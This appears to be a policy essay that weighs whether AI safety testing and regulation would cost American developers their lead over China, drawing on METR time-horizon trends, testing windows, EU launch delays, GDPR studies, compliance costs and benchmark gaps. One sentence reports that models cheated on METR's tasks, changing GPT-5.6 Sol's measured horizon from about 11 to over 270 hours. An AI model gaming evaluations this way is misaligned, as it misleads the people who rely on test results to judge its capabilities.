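The argument that safety rules will hand the lead to China predates the disputes of 2026. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter article, traces it through earlier American debates about privacy and antitrust. In a hearing on data privacy, for example, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors if they could not innovate in areas like facial recognition. For AI, parts of the argument can now be checked against figures.

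### How far the frontier moves during a wait

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or 109.5 days. The growth during a wait of *d* days is therefore:

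2^(*d* ÷ 109.5) − 1

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time was 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. The table shows growth at both rates.

| Length of wait | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 129 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 8% |
| 30 days | 21% | 17% |
| 42 days | 30% | 25% |
| 90 days | 77% | 62% |

Suppose the best models can do 20-hour tasks when a government test begins. At the faster rate, the best models will do 24-hour tasks after 30 days and 35-hour tasks after 90. On this measure, cutting the American window from 90 days to 30 made a large difference.

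The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as people differ from one another. Cheating by models adds more uncertainty, since METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

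A 21% longer time horizon also doesn't make a model 21% more useful. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale with units of equal value. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projected one. A customer who waits 30 days for a model may therefore lose much less than the table suggests.

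### Why a test costs less than the table suggests

The table would show a developer's actual loss only if all its work stopped during the test. Normally, its researchers keep working on the next model. Suppose a company plans releases for January, May and September, and each must wait 30 days for testing. If research continues at its usual speed, the third model is 30 days late, not 90.

The delay can accumulate if a rule also stops the developer from using a new model in its own research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed such a rule to slow the process by which AI systems help build better ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, which simulates a path to artificial superintelligence (ASI) that may never happen.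 In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Each delay is more than twice the length of a single wait, presumably because the wait applies to several generations of models. The delays aren't longer because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

The American order of June 2026 concerns access before release and does not restrict internal use. Developers already use their best models before the public gets them. Metavert reports METR's estimate that in February and March 2026 the best public models had a time horizon of about 12 hours, while companies' internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. Brinton calculated in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between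 late February and late September. Counting the period when Fable 5 was offline raised the average only to 5.4 points.

Testing can also overlap with training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model saved during training. The waiting period for a version would start when the auditor received its fingerprint, so much of it could pass while engineers finished the product. The developer would have to release the version it submitted or persuade the auditor that the final one was similar enough, or the waiting period would restart.

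The effect of a delay on competition depends on who else has to wait. A company that waits alone loses time against all its competitors. If every American developer waits 30 days, none gains on the others, though customers get the models later. A Chinese developer gains up to 30 days on all of them unless it also has to wait, which China's filing process can require.

### How long developers test and wait

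OpenAI allowed six months to test GPT-4 in 2023. By April 2025 it was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, according to a Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One tester called the change "reckless". Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also describes a fall from months to days. Better automated tests may explain part of the reduction, but competition gives OpenAI a strong reason to shorten testing. At METR's latest rate of growth, time horizons (the length of tasks AI models can complete) would more than triple during a six-month test.

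Anthropic recently delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

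This voluntary six-week delay is longer than the government's full 30-day window and more than three times the 13 days between GPT-5.6's preview and public launch. Each day of it may also set the company back more, because a delay in pretraining holds back development itself. Anthropic would not have chosen to wait if it believed the delay would ruin it. However, it benefits from a reputation for caution, and Amodei's essay gives no figure for the revenue or lead the company says it has given up for safety over the years.

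Investors did not treat the news as a disaster. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. A one-day rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the news, since other news also affects share prices.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei proposes a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic is starting the shorter wait alone. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

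### AI products that reached Europe late

Companies have launched several AI products late in the EU, or withheld them, and blamed regulation, often laws other than the AI Act.

| Company and year | What happened in the EU | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2024 | Delayed Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices | Digital Markets Act (competition) |
| Meta, 2024 | Delayed a safety tool | GDPR (privacy) |
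| OpenAI, 2024 | Delayed an AI product | AI Act |
| Apple, 2026 | Withheld Siri AI from iPhones, iPads and watches | Digital Markets Act |

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) matches the first three cases to these laws. Meta's case is unusual because the delayed product was meant to protect users. The company's vice president for content policy said European regulation can sometimes slow down "safety and integrity tools like this".

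The Siri case helps to separate the effects of the Digital Markets Act from those of the AI Act. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that Europeans would get the new assistant on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. As 9to5Mac (2026) explains, those devices are not subject to the same "gatekeeper" duties, which the Digital Markets Act places on dominant platforms. The AI Act does not distinguish between a Mac and an iPhone, so if it had been the obstacle, Apple would have had the same reason to withhold the assistant from both.

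Even the competition law may not fully explain the delay. Apple says it proposed an EU version that would limit the data available to virtual assistants, and that the European Commission accepted none of its suggestions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won't Engage* (2026). *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that critics think Apple is publicly blaming the law to put pressure on the EU. After the 2024 delay, the Commission's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, called Apple's decision a "stunning" declaration that it was disabling competition, according to PocketGamer.biz's *EU*.

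Some iPhone features that Apple withheld from the EU in 2024 arrived months after their release elsewhere, and others were still missing in June 2026, according to *Siri AI Delayed Indefinitely in the EU for iOS 27* (Mitchell, 2026). Chinese users also have to wait for the new Siri, for different regulatory and technical reasons.

Euronews (2025) reports that many AI companies have delayed European launches because of concerns about complying with the AI Act, so the Act probably has some effect. The Centre for the Governance of AI puts the share of releases delayed or withheld at 11% in the EU and 7% in Britain, which has no AI Act but kept a privacy law much like the EU's. If Britain shows what would have happened without the EU's newer laws, those laws together delayed or blocked about four releases in every hundred, and that is roughly the most the AI Act could account for. But companies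 sometimes treat Europe as one market, so an EU rule could also delay a British launch, which would make this estimate too low.

### Studies of regulation and innovation

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, is the closest precedent with good data. It took effect in May 2018 and applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared funding for young technology firms in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of deals in the EU fell by about 18% and the average deal size by about 40%. The comparison removes worldwide changes in investment, but it also counts an American boom as a European loss. For example, if American deals had risen by 10% while European deals stayed level, the method would show a European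 loss of about 9%. The study also covered only the first few months of the law, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the lost apps would have had few users, but developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so fewer launches mean fewer successes. They estimated that users' long-run benefit from apps would be about a third lower, without counting the value of better privacy. The result depends partly on timing, so other changes to the store at the time could have contributed.

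A third study examined French labour law, under which many rules begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that firms just below that size were less likely to innovate, apparently because growth would bring new obligations. Using an economic model, it estimated the total loss to French innovation at about 5%. The rules discouraged small improvements more than radical inventions.

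These studies are good evidence that regulation can reduce innovation and that small firms are vulnerable. They apply better to the AI Act's high-risk duties, which burden small companies most, than to tests of frontier models. A few thousand euros of legal work may make the developer of a free app give up, but it will not stop a company that spends billions on computing. Few firms are close to the revenue threshold in California's SB 53.

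Regulation can also direct innovation. Navigating AI Risks credits safety requirements with encouraging airbags and antilock brakes. It also describes a 1974 American law that limited cardholders' liability for credit card fraud. Payment companies could no longer pass those losses on to customers, so they built one of the first commercial neural networks to detect suspicious purchases. These are selected successes, and the article does not estimate what the rules cost.

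### Compliance as a share of spending

No developer or government appears to have published an estimate of what share of development spending goes to frontier safety compliance. The 17% figure from the European Commission's 2021 study is a poor substitute because it is for an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. A €1 billion model costs almost 6,000 times as much but doesn't take 6,000 times as many hours to document.

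Staff hired to meet legal safety requirements would probably account for a small share of a large developer's spending. Early-career research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and training, employing 100 people at that salary only because of these requirements would cost $35 million, or 0.35% of its spending. Even 1,000 people would cost only 3.5%. This rough estimate leaves out the computing power for tests and for any safeguards the law requires.

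Delay could easily cost more than the 100 employees. If a new model would bring in an extra $5 billion a year, a 30-day wait would postpone about $410 million of revenue, nearly twelve times the cost of those employees. Some customers will buy later, so the permanent loss would be smaller. A developer could reasonably accept the paperwork but still strongly oppose a launch delay.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

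The size of the American lead depends on how one measures it. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

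Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the performance gap at only 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). The two results are compatible, because a small difference in score can take months to close. At METR's latest rate, a four-month lag means American models can do tasks about twice as long, and a seven-month lag means almost four times as long.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the tests, but the result, like the review of MiniMax's M4, is consistent with a US lead of months.

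A test before release would use up part of that lead. A 30-day test would use up a quarter of a four-month lead or a seventh of a seven-month lead, and a 90-day test would use up three quarters of the four-month lead. These are upper limits, mainly because research continues during the test. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making superintelligence safe would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

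Computing power explains much more of the gap between American and Chinese developers than safety rules do. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Developers use most of their computing power for experiments, so a company with less of it has fewer chances to discover better methods. American controls on chip exports and China's weaker chip industry make the shortage hard for Chinese developers to fix.

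Money and talent add to the American advantage. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's account of the Stanford report. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices in China. But China produces 41% of the most-cited papers, so it does not lack capable researchers.

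Chinese companies can make up some of the difference by training their models on answers from American ones. Epoch AI's essay estimates that this could cut the computing power they need severalfold, though probably not tenfold. The essay does not list safety rules in either country among the causes of the gap.

Nobody can isolate a small effect of regulation from the size of China's lag behind the United States in AI. China has had stricter rules for chatbots since August 2023, but Navigating AI Risks reported that year that researchers and investors already placed Chinese companies well behind before those rules took effect. Chip supply and investment have also changed at the same time as both countries' rules.

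### Whether an accident would cost more time

Supporters of safety rules argue that an accident or public distrust would slow AI more than testing does. Navigating AI Risks gives two precedents. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which followed poor enforcement of safety rules, turned the Japanese public against nuclear power and badly damaged the industry. Concorde drew fewer passengers after its only fatal crash, in 2000, and left service three years later.

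The nuclear example is the better one because a failure at one plant affected others that had not failed. Concorde is a weaker example because it was also old and expensive to run, and air travel fell after the September 2001 attacks. Both technologies had substitutes, such as gas power stations and ordinary jets. Companies that depend on AI might find it harder to stop using it, and a fault in one model might only send customers to a rival.

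If a safety test takes *d* days and a serious accident would set AI back by *L* days, the test saves time on average when it reduces the chance of such an accident by more than *d* ÷ *L*. For a 30-day test and a two-year setback, the break-even reduction is 30 ÷ 730, or about 4 percentage points. A single test of one model may not achieve that. But the calculation includes only lost time, and preventing deaths or damage would justify a test at a much smaller reduction in risk.

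Nobody has measured the reduction in risk or the length of the setback. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that large companies and operators of critical infrastructure may hesitate to use new models if they are unsure of the dangers, but offer no data. Navigating AI Risks cites a survey in which 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. China regulated AI more heavily, but the survey does not show that regulation caused the difference.

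The withdrawal of Fable 5 is a small example from AI. If a test before launch had found the weakness, Anthropic might have avoided almost three weeks offline, which was longer than the hold on GPT-5.6. But the government caused the withdrawal, and customers had not lost confidence in the model.
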